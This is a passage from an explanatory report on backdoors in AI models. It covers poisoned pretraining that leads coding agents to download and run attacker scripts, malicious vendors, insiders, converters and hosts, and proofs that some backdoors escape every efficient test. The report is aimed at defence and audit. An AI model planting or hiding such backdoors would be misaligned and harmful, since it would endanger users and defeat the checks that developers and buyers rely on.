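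A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful payload and included post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% was poison, and then trained them into coding agents on clean data only. The trigger was a file path containing the folder name "anthropic". The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address, which the attacker can rewrite at any time. Many of the poisoned documents described this link between path and command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix.

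After all the clean post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 92.7% would mean a rate of about 8% per attempt, and the average would be higher if some prompts were much more susceptible than others. Even 8% is enough for an attacker whose trigger appears throughout the day on the victim's machine. With a trigger made of ten rare punctuation marks, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the agents issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on standard tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

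At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the poison comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens (250 documents) that Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also report some success with the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' figure. So a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a weak version of a dangerous backdoor, but the 92.7% result took far more poisoned data.

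The relevant evidence about web contributors is data provenance, a record of where each document came from and when the developer collected it. The record should include a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that changes if the document's contents change. If the list of addresses came with hashes, a developer would notice that the page at an expired domain had changed since the list was made. Hashes don't help against a Wikipedia edit made before the snapshot, because they are computed from text that is already poisoned.

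Reading samples of the data doesn't help much either. If the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, a team that read 100,000 of them would have about a 9% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. They would notice one made of gibberish, but probably not one that looked like a note about a software fix. An automatic filter is more promising. One that removed 60% of the 250 would leave 100, and 100 poisoned documents failed to backdoor any of the models Souly and colleagues trained, though an attacker who expected the filter could write more documents.

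### Contractors and data vendors

Developers often buy post-training examples from outside companies. An attacker with a job or contract supplying these examples can write them or choose their labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. Adding clean data doesn't dilute such an attack much. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

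Preference training, the next step in post-training, can deactivate a backdoor. The model learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Clean preference data deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor's success rate only fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The likely reason is that the collection is about refusing harmful requests, which is the behaviour the first backdoor altered. It has little to do with which command to run in a folder, which is what Hu and colleagues' backdoor affected. Clean later training is therefore evidence against some backdoors and not others, and the developer doesn't know which kind they might have. An attacker who supplies the preference data can also swap the better and worse answers whenever the trigger appears, although changing labels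 alone has limited power.

A developer can ask a second vendor to label a random share of the examples independently. If 90 examples are bad and the second vendor relabels 5% of all the examples, there is about a 1% chance that the sample contains none of the bad ones. The developer still has to pick out the few bad labels from the ordinary disagreements between the vendors. This should be easy when the bad example is an answer to a harmful request, and much harder when the vendors are judging which of two working programs is better written.

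### The people who run the training

A training provider controls the code, the order of the examples, the random numbers and the finished weights. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier demonstrations of backdoors planted through the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong an answer is, and through data augmentation, which makes altered copies of training examples. Shumailov and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor by changing only the order in which clean examples reached the model, so an auditor could inspect every example in that dataset and find nothing wrong.

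An insider is an employee who has some of the same access and acts without the employer's knowledge. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) lists insiders with access to development or deployment systems among its realistic attackers. Someone who can overwrite one weights file doesn't need to touch the training data. Reese and colleagues describe how this works in a language model, where certain middle layers act like a lookup table. One half of such a layer recognises a subject and the other half supplies what the model associates with it. The attacker calculates a new entry that links the trigger to the target behaviour and writes it into the weights. A team that tried this on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters often reached success rates near 100%, with negligible loss of ordinary performance.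 Another team used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger.

Three kinds of evidence address these two positions, and they work best together.

- A training transcript records the data, the code, the random seed and the weights at regular intervals. An auditor can start from one saved set of weights, repeat the next stretch of training and check that it leads to the next saved set.
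- A publicly fixed seed takes away the provider's freedom to choose the random numbers, which determine the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. The provider first publishes hashes of the data and code, and then uses a number that nobody controls, such as the next day's lottery draw. The order matters, because a provider who knows the seed in advance can adapt the data to it.
- Independent retraining means that someone else repeats the entire run. With the same seed and a fully repeatable set-up, the result should match the original weights. With a different seed the weights will differ anyway, so the comparison can't reveal tampering, but the buyer can use the retrained model instead.

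Spot checks of a transcript usually catch widespread tampering but can easily miss a single edit. Suppose an auditor repeats 300 of a run's 1,000 stretches, chosen at random. If the provider tampered with ten stretches, the auditor will miss all ten only about 3% of the time. If an insider edited the weights once, the auditor will miss it 70% of the time, and avoiding that risk means repeating the whole run, which takes about as much computation as the original. Exact repetition is also hard because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the sums slightly. The auditor therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a small enough edit could be mistaken for one.

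Even a perfect match shows only that this data and this code produced these weights. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, the auditor will reproduce the backdoor. Fixing the seed doesn't protect against poisoned data either, but it does prevent an attacker from manipulating the randomness, as some proofs of undetectability require.

### Fine-tuners and re-uploaders

Many models on public websites are modified versions of other people's models. Reese and colleagues considered an attacker who downloads a well-known model, fine-tunes it to add a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. This takes an ordinary account and modest computing power. Some people publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that users apply to the original weights. Microsoft planted backdoors in open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters to test a scanner, and the tests covered adapter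 methods.

A fine-tuned model is easier to check than one trained from scratch, because the original is usually available. A buyer can download the original from its publisher, subtract its weights from the new ones and study the difference. Reese and colleagues report that having the original made detection significantly easier. But honest fine-tuning changes the weights too, so a difference isn't suspicious in itself. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

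A re-uploader may be able to use a model's original name instead of a similar one. Langford and colleagues describe attacks on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, in which attackers registered names that once belonged to other people's models. A program that loaded one of these models by name could then fetch the attacker's file.

Hashes and signatures protect well against an attacker in this position. The developer publishes the hash of the weights file, and the user checks that the downloaded copy has the same hash. A digital signature adds proof that the hash came from someone who holds the developer's secret key, so an attacker who replaces the file can't simply replace the published hash too. Neither shows that the original file had no backdoor. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the poisoned model in good faith. Langford and colleagues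 also mention an attack on PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build neural networks, which abused an automated feature of the code-hosting site GitHub and allowed arbitrary code injection. If an attacker got into a developer's systems before the signing step, the signature on the altered file would still be valid.

### Converters and hosts

Before a model runs, somebody usually converts it, and each conversion produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover.

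Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns nearly equal weights of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0 and 1. Whoever sets the weights can choose values that behave well at full precision but form a backdoor once an honest user rounds them. Langford and colleagues cite a demonstration by Ma and colleagues (2023) that quantisation can introduce backdoors. A scan of the original weights could therefore miss a backdoor in the quantised copy that the company runs.

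Compilation translates a network into instructions for a particular kind of hardware. Clifford and colleagues (2024), as described by Küchler and colleagues, showed that a malicious compiler can turn a clean model into one with a backdoor that testers can't detect from its answers alone. Model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when somebody loads them. Microsoft treats this as a conventional security problem, with malware scanning as the first line of defence, but a clean scan isn't evidence that the weights are free of backdoors. A language model also comes with a chat template, a short piece of code that adds markers around the user's message before the model processes it. Templates can contain conditions, so someone could edit one to add a hidden instruction whenever a certain word appears, without changing the weights.

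The best protection against a malicious converter is for users to convert the signed original themselves with a repeatable procedure, or to have two parties convert it separately and compare hashes. The original weights could still have been prepared to misbehave after rounding, or both parties could have used the same compromised tool. Templates are short enough to check by reading them.

A hosting provider runs the model and sells access to it. The provider can change anything, including the model itself, and its customers see only the answers. Küchler and colleagues built a backdoor for this setting. Servers commonly process several users' requests together in a batch. The backdoor added a few operations to the network that copied memory from one user's place in the batch to another's when a request began with a certain string. The attacker could then read or replace another customer's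 answer.

Their defence is one of the few ways to prove that a type of backdoor is absent. They wrote a program that traces information through the network's operations and proves that no user's input can affect another user's output. The proof covers only that property, so a backdoor that responds only to the user's own input would pass. It also assumes that the compiler translates the network correctly. More than 200 models from Hugging Face failed the check, apparently without anyone intending it. They failed because of dynamic quantisation, which sets the rounding according to the numbers in the current batch, so each user's request slightly affects the other users' outputs.

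A customer of a hosted model can't run this check without the provider's cooperation. The customer could detect a careless substitution by comparing the hosted model's answers with a local copy's, but would miss a backdoor if none of the test inputs contained its trigger. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which would at least tie the service to a particular file.

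### Can a buyer spot a changed design?

Küchler and colleagues' backdoor is a change to the network's architecture. TrojAI set this class of backdoor aside because Reese and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a buyer to check a network's design on delivery. Architecture backdoors are still worth some effort to an attacker because they can survive retraining from scratch, the remedy a suspicious buyer would trust most. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced one that survived such retraining on a completely new dataset.

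Langford and colleagues showed why this works and extended it to any trigger. They built logic gates from operations that networks already use. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{sign}(2 - a - b)$ is 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise. This is a NAND gate, and enough NAND gates can compute any yes-or-no function of the input, including whether the trigger is present. The gates contain no weights, so training cannot change them.

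Langford and colleagues then asked machine-learning developers to review model definitions. The developers identified the suspicious components in only 37% of cases, and language models did better. When comparing two versions of a model, the developers preferred the backdoored one 33% of the time, mostly because of coding style.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, repeated the exercise with modern models that process both images and text. Their backdoor adds a fixed vector $s$ to the network's internal state $\phi_i(x)$ at one layer:

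$$\tilde{\phi}_i(x) = \phi_i(x) + s\,T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is 1 if the trigger word is in the input and 0 otherwise. They calculated $s$ from the difference between the network's average state on prompts that contain the concept they wanted to introduce and on prompts that don't. In one test, the trigger made two models call every explicitly harmful image harmless, while their accuracy without it was unchanged.

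The backdoor took up 1–1.5% of the file that defines the network. Fourteen practitioners, most of them PhD students, had 15 minutes to compare a clean and a backdoored version of each of two models and choose the version they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern, and a majority preferred the backdoored version of each model. Briglia and colleagues then told them there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One of the 14 found it in one model, nobody found it in the other, and several flagged harmless code instead. Briglia and colleagues call this evidence qualitative because the group was small.

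The experiment is a harsh test of reading code, though it only partly tests Reese and colleagues' argument. They proposed comparing a model with its published design, but the participants didn't know which file in each pair was the official one. With a trusted original, a standard file-comparison program would have listed the added lines within a second, and someone would have had to explain them.

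The more serious problem is that a single trusted original may not exist. Langford and colleagues point out that the version of ResNet18, a very common image network, in PyTorch's own library differs from both the published design and a popular community version. A buyer who asked about every difference would get many innocent explanations, and a false explanation for a malicious change could sound just like them. If an architecture matches its official source, it is reasonable to rule out an added backdoor in the design. For a new or customised design, inspecting the definition gives weak evidence unless the inspectors knew what to look for and had tools to help. The comparison should also cover the operations that run after conversion, since a compiler can add a backdoor that isn't in the source file.

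### Claims that the evidence can support

| Attacker position | Wording of the limited claim | Supporting evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-data contributor | "Every pretraining document matches the copy on our dated source list, and our filters have checked it." | Source records, hashes, filter logs | Poison already on the page at collection; poison that reads like ordinary prose |
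| Labelling or data vendor | "A second vendor independently relabelled a random 5% of examples, and we investigated the disagreements." | Authorship records, double labelling | Collusion; bad examples that look like differences of taste |
| Training provider | "This data, code and publicly drawn seed produced these weights." | Transcript, repeated stretches of training, independent retraining | Poisoned data; malicious code that nobody noticed; edits within the numerical tolerance |
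| Insider | "Nobody changed the weights between the last training step and the signing." | Hashes at each handover, access logs, full replay of the transcript | Staff who control the logs; changes during an unchecked stretch |
| Author of the network definition | "The network performs only the operations in the official design." | Comparison with a trusted original, before and after conversion | New or customised designs; several conflicting originals |
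| Fine-tuner or adapter author | "This model differs from the named original only by this fine-tuning run." | Original from its publisher, weight differences, fine-tuning data and code | A backdoor in the original or in the fine-tuning data |
| Re-uploader | "This is the file that the named developer released." | Hash and digital signature | Anything wrong with the file before the developer signed it; a stolen key |
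| Converter | "We converted the signed original ourselves, and a second party got the same file." | Repeatable conversion, inspection of the template, malware scan | Weights prepared to misbehave after rounding; a compromised tool that both parties used |
| Hosting provider | "The service runs this file, and no customer's request can affect another's answer." | Signed hardware statement, information-flow check | Backdoors that respond to the customer's own input; faults in the hardware or compiler |

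## Can a backdoor be hidden so that no practical test finds it?

Most of the evidence in the previous section depends on records that a supplier may be unable or unwilling to share. A buyer without those records can still test the model. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that for some kinds of network, testing can't make up for the missing records, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

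In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest firm builds in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a very slight change, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

### The undetectability game

The definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest training procedure that the bank ordered. Backdoor, which the dishonest firm runs instead, produces a classifier and a secret key. Activate uses the key to change an input slightly so that the backdoored classifier puts it in the opposite class.

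Imagine a referee who tosses a coin, runs either Train or Backdoor depending on the result, and gives the classifier to a tester. The tester has to say which algorithm produced it. They may know exactly how both algorithms work, but they see neither the coin nor the key. The tester's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[\text{flags a model from Backdoor}] - \Pr[\text{flags a model from Train}]\right|.$$

A scanner's advantage is the share of backdoored models it catches minus the share of clean models it flags. The invented scanner in the ten-model example caught 80% of the backdoored models and flagged 20% of the clean ones, so its advantage was 0.6. Flagging models at random, or flagging all of them, gives an advantage of 0.

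A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter $n$, which the attacker chooses and works like the length of a cryptographic key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, as $2^{-n}$ does. The definition therefore describes what happens as $n$ grows, and doesn't determine how long a test of one particular network would take.

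The definition has two main versions. In black-box undetectability, the tester can only send inputs to the classifier and read its answers. In white-box undetectability, the tester also has the classifier's complete design and all its weights.

Undetectability also limits certifiers, which are more modest tools than scanners because they approve a model only when sure it has no backdoor and otherwise decline to judge. If an efficient certifier approved 30% of honest models and no backdoored ones, a tester could use its approvals to tell the two apart with an advantage of 0.3, which contradicts undetectability. So an efficient certifier that never approves a backdoored model must decline to judge almost every honest one too. Goldwasser and colleagues argue similarly that even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for that method would give a classifier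 that looks the same to any efficient tester but has an adversarial example next to every input.

### A signature check beside the classifier

The black-box construction works on any classifier. In a simplified version with a checksum, the attacker takes a colour picture with 150,528 values, scaled so that mid-grey is 0, divides the values into 2,048 groups of 73 or 74, and picks a secret string of 2,048 bits. The picture passes the checksum if, in every group, the count of non-negative values is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. An ordinary picture passes with probability $2^{-2048}$. The attacker can make any picture pass by flipping the sign of at most one value in each group, or at most 1.4% of the values. If they choose values close to mid-grey, the change is hardly visible.

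The attacker then adds a few neurons that compute the checksum and a switch that overrides the classifier when the checksum passes. Neurons can do this because they can imitate logic gates, like the ones in Langford and colleagues' architecture backdoor.

The checksum's secret string is in the network, so anyone who reads the network can use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. The owner of a signature scheme generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. They use the signing key to produce a signature $\sigma$ for a message, and anyone with the verification key can check that $\sigma$ belongs to that message. In a secure scheme, nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many messages of their choice.

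The full construction has four steps.

1. The attacker generates a pair of keys and puts only the verification key in the network.
2. The network treats each input $x$ as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a string $\sigma$ as long as a signature. In a picture, the signs of certain values can encode the bits.
3. A group of neurons beside the original classifier $h$ checks whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature for $w$ and $y$ together.
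4. If the signature is invalid, the network outputs $h(x)$. If it is valid, the network outputs the class that $y$ specifies.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ to the class they want, signs $w$ and $y$, and writes the signature into the input. If signatures are $n$ bits long, this changes at most $n+1$ bits.

The backdoored network and the original classifier can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who finds such an input without the signing key has forged a signature, so a method that found these inputs efficiently would break the signature scheme. If the scheme is secure, an efficient tester sees the same answers from both and has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart, whether they search randomly or cleverly.

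The theorem's only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Secure signatures can be built from them. The theorem rules out certifying any type of model from its answers alone, however many queries a tester can practically make and however they choose them. It applies most directly to customers of a hosted model, who never see the weights.

### What the weights give away

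A tester who can read the weights of this network has a much easier job. Honest training doesn't produce a signature checker with a switch that overrides the classifier, so finding one is strong evidence that somebody planted it. The tester couldn't trigger the backdoor, because the network contains the verification key but not the signing key, but they could prove this without triggering it. They could also delete the neurons involved. If the attacker added neurons to make room for the check, the network would no longer match the design the buyer ordered.

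Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the checker less conspicuous by using a signature scheme that a network of only four layers can check, with some neurons computing sine functions. If the original network has at least four layers, the backdoor need not add any. They think that such a network would look more natural, but they could not prove that it is white-box undetectable. To get that guarantee, they instead hid a backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from.

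### Layers in the random weights

A random Fourier feature network is a simple type of classifier with one hidden layer, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Each hidden neuron $i$ has a list of weights $g_i$, one per input value, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It also has a random shift $b_i$ between 0 and 1. Training leaves these numbers alone and sets only the output weights $w_i$. The classifier is

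$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying each weight by its input value and adding up the results. The sign of the sum decides between the two classes.

The attacker follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and changes only how they draw the weights $g_i$. They choose a secret list of numbers $s$, the backdoor key, and draw each neuron's weights so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is extremely close to a whole number plus a half. To activate the backdoor, they add $s$ to the input.

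Suppose that for one neuron $\langle g, x\rangle + b$ is 0.1 and $\langle g, s\rangle$ is 3.5. Before the change, the neuron's output is $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1) = 0.81$. After it, the output is $\cos(2\pi \times 3.6) = -0.81$. The same thing happens to every neuron, so the whole sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The method for training the output weights doesn't matter, and it can even be one designed to resist adversarial examples. (The proof does assume that the sum is never extremely close to zero, because tiny errors could then decide the answer.)

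Most entries of $s$ are zero, so the attacker alters only a small share of the input values. Each altered value changes by about 2 units, and whether anyone would notice depends on the scale of the inputs.

The neurons' weights now fall into thin, evenly spaced layers in the direction of $s$, which is why one name for this distribution is "Gaussian pancakes". In directions unrelated to $s$, they follow an ordinary bell curve. For example, suppose $s$ has 100 non-zero values. Its length is then 20, the values of $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ have a standard deviation of 20, and about 95% of the neurons lie on the 80 layers between −40 and 40. If a tester's guess at $s$ is off by half a unit, the layers blur into a smooth curve. Even a tester who knows the length of $s$ and which 100 values are non-zero would have roughly a 1 in $10^{160}$ chance of guessing a direction that is close enough.

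### The problem a tester would have to solve

Guessing is a poor way to search, so the proof needs an assumption about better ones. It uses a problem called continuous learning with errors, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang studied in 2021. The solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, in which $y$ is a list of normally distributed random numbers. There are two possibilities:

- $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with $y$.
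- $z$ is the fractional part of $\gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e$, where $s$ is a secret direction, $\gamma$ is a large constant and $e$ is a small random error.

The solver has to determine which of these is true. In the second case, the lists $y$ whose $z$ is close to one half form exactly the layers that the attacker wants, so the attacker's weights are as hard to recognise as the pairs.

Bruna and colleagues showed that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. One such problem is to decide whether the shortest distance between two points is below a given length or far above it. This is easy to see on a two-dimensional drawing, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient method, even for a quantum computer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on this. An efficient solver for the pairs would give an efficient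 quantum method for these problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones.

The last step is to take a batch of weight lists that are either all ordinary or all layered, use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights honestly, and give the network to the tester. The two cases differ only in how the hidden weights were drawn, so a tester who can recognise a backdoored network can also recognise layered weights. An efficient test for the backdoor would therefore solve the lattice problems.

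This means no efficient test can certify that a random Fourier feature network has no backdoor, even if the tester has the weights, the design and the training data. Rerunning the training doesn't help either, unless the random numbers come from a publicly fixed seed.

Unlike the signature version, this backdoor is activated by adding the same $s$ every time, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can subtract to get the key. They can then activate the backdoor themselves. They can also compute $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ for every neuron, and if thousands of results all end in .5, the weights didn't come from an honest random draw. A single intercepted pair would be enough to establish intent, which usually takes outside evidence.

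### A hidden spread in a ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$. ReLU is much more common in modern networks than the cosine. The classifier averages the neurons' outputs and outputs "yes" if the average is above a threshold.

An honest trainer again draws the weights from a normal distribution with variance 1. The attacker draws them with a slightly larger variance, $1 + \theta$, in one secret direction $\nu$ that involves only a few input values. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input for some number $\lambda$. The neurons' inputs then vary more, and because ReLU cuts off the negative ones, the average output rises. This can turn a "no" into a "yes" by raising the average above the threshold, but it can't turn a "yes" into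 a "no".

The construction is rougher than the Fourier one. For an input of length 1, with $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the trigger raises the backdoored network's average output from 0.40 to 1.20. But adding any list of numbers of length 2 that is unrelated to the input raises the average of a network without the backdoor to 0.89, because the input is longer. Only the backdoored network's average exceeds a threshold of 1, but both averages exceed a threshold of 0.5, so at that threshold the attacker hardly needs a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the construction and included it to show that the approach is general.

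Its assumption concerns sparse principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and the sparse version looks for a direction that involves only a few of the variables. The problem is to decide whether a set of samples has such a direction or is ordinary noise. Earlier researchers linked its difficulty to the planted clique problem. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other, the largest group who all know one another will contain only a few dozen people. Suppose someone secretly picks 300 people and introduces them all to each other. That group is far larger than chance would produce, yet nobody knows an efficient way to tell that it exists. Researchers conjecture that there is no efficient way when the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 1,000 in this example.

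Under that conjecture, no efficient test can certify a network of this kind from its weights. The conjecture is about typical random cases, so it lacks the worst-case support that the lattice assumption has. In both white-box constructions, the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, whereas developers normally train every layer. The next section covers how far the proofs extend beyond this setting.

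### Obfuscating a whole network

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. They use program obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make its code as hard as possible to understand without changing what it does. They assume that developers obfuscate every network before release to protect their designs and private training data.

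An honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. An attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

The obfuscation has to satisfy a property called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell which of them an obfuscated circuit came from. This isn't enough by itself, because a backdoored circuit does give different outputs on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues close the gap with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can tell from truly random ones. The argument goes like this:

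- The attacker picks a secret seed, runs it through the generator and stores the result in the circuit. The backdoor opens only when the input contains a seed that produces the stored string.
- If someone replaced the stored string with a truly random one, no efficient tester would notice, since noticing would mean telling the generator's output from random bits.
- The generator can produce at most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings. With $\lambda = 128$, the chance that any seed produces a random string is at most about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$.
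- A circuit with a string that no seed produces never opens its backdoor. It behaves exactly like the honest circuit, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

The attacker hides the seed in the least significant digits of the input, such as the pennies in an applicant's salary. The backdoor that Kalavasis and colleagues built also requires a valid signature, so someone who sees triggered inputs can't make new ones. It therefore combines the strengths of the two kinds that Goldwasser and colleagues built.

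Text has no least significant digits, so for language models the attacker has to hide the seed in the wording of the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume this is possible and give a simple example in which a typo in a given word stands for 1 and the normal spelling for 0. A random 128-bit seed would need about 64 typos, which a reader would surely notice, so a real attacker would need a subtler code. The released model contains two language models, an honest one and a malicious one that takes over when the seed appears. This version has no signature because it is unclear how to split a text into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature.

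It is unclear how much computation the attack would take. The theorem guarantees only that its running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the security parameters, which could still be far too slow to be practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". A network with a billion weights needs very roughly a trillion logic gates to produce one token. If obfuscation only squared that number (an illustrative assumption), a computer that evaluated $10^{18}$ gates per second would take 11 or 12 days per token. Candidate methods for indistinguishability obfuscation exist under standard assumptions, but Kalavasis and colleagues leave practical versions of the attack, which would use weaker obfuscation, to future work.

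The attacker also needs the buyer to accept an obfuscated network. One purpose of obfuscation is to stop others from reusing parts of a model, so a buyer who wants to fine-tune it would have good reason to refuse. The theorem shows that testing can't certify an obfuscated network under these assumptions. It doesn't cover the same network before obfuscation, where an inspector might find the added check in the same way as the signature checker above. A buyer could reasonably treat obfuscation as a warning sign, at least until honest developers commonly use it.

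### One detector against every attack

The attackers discussed so far control a model's training or release. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can only replace some of the training examples, like the web contributors and data vendors of the previous section. They ask whether a single detector with unlimited computing power can work against every attack of this kind.

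In the set-up used by Pichler and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the training set is clean or each of its $N$ examples has a chance $\gamma$ of being poisoned. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and has to guess which case occurred. Its risk is the chance of a wrong guess, which is the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, so random guessing has a risk of 0.5. The researchers say that almost all published defences ignore the false-alarm rate, because their designers test them only on backdoored models.

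Poison drawn from the same distribution as the clean data would be undetectable but pointless. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only poison that barely overlaps with clean data, meaning that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least $1 - \beta$ for a small $\beta$. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They also give the detector the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean examples. A detector with this information could train the model itself and then do whatever a detector that is given the model does, so a limit on the better-informed detector applies to both.

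Let $|\mathcal{X}|$ be the number of different examples that could exist. When it is large, guaranteeing a risk of at most $\alpha$ takes a training set of at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

If $|\mathcal{X}|$ is infinite, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing, however large the training set. Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several well-known datasets, with a risk of 10% and $\beta = 0.001$.

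| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | $10^{6.35}$ | $10^{1}$ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | $10^{13.51}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^{21.86}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Handwritten digits in pure black and white | $2^{784}$ | $10^{116}$ |
| ImageNet photographs | $256^{150528}$ | $10^{181252}$ |

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Suppose all possible examples are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker secretly chooses one in a thousand of them and draws the poison only from those. Each poisoned example looks ordinary. The only clue is that examples repeat sooner than they would in clean data, and the first repeat takes about $\sqrt{\beta|\mathcal{X}|}$ draws.

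This also shows why the theorem is less discouraging than it looks from the table. An attacker who draws poison from a random subset gets no useful trigger, and in real photographs some arrangements of pixels are far more likely than others. The bound applies to a guarantee that holds for every possible kind of data and poison. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, as published detectors have shown.

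They also give a small example in which the attack does change the model's behaviour. Each data point has two coordinates and a label of 1 or −1. The detector combines these into one number per point, then runs a standard statistical test of whether the numbers follow the distribution expected from clean data. The attacker, who knows the formula, flips the labels of about half of the 150 points and shifts the points by exactly the amount that leaves the distribution of the numbers unchanged. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the test gives a p-value of 0.24, so the detector finds nothing unusual. A different formula would probably catch this attack, but an attacker who knew that formula could choose a different shift.

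Detection against every attack is possible when examples can take very few values. If they can take only 10 values and the attacker poisons 10% of the training set, a theorem shows that about 27,000 training examples are enough to guarantee a risk of at most 10%. With 100 possible values, the figure is about 3.8 million. Pichler and colleagues also show that the number of values need not be small if the possible distributions are restricted enough for a detector to learn to recognise unusual data from clean samples alone. A detector with the training set can then do almost as well as one that knows the attack exactly.

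A scanner's designer can therefore get around this limit by stating which attacks and kinds of data the scanner covers. This wouldn't help against the layered weights of a random Fourier feature network, because the tester in that game already knows every detail of the attack except the key and still can't find the backdoor without solving the lattice problems.

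## Do the proofs of undetectability apply to deployed networks?

The proofs do not yet apply to most deployed networks. The white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues cover only networks with a single hidden layer that keeps its random starting weights. The proofs depend on that layer because its honest weights have a known distribution, which a tester can compare with the suspect weights.

Nobody can write down such a distribution for a pretrained image classifier or language model, because its weights result from many thousands of training steps on particular data, and nobody knows how likely training was to produce those weights rather than others. A proof that a backdoor in such a model is undetectable therefore has to specify what the tester compares the model with. Researchers tried three options in 2026: a deep network that still has one random layer, a trained network with random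 noise added, and an ordinary trained network, for which there is only a conjecture.

### Deep networks with one random layer

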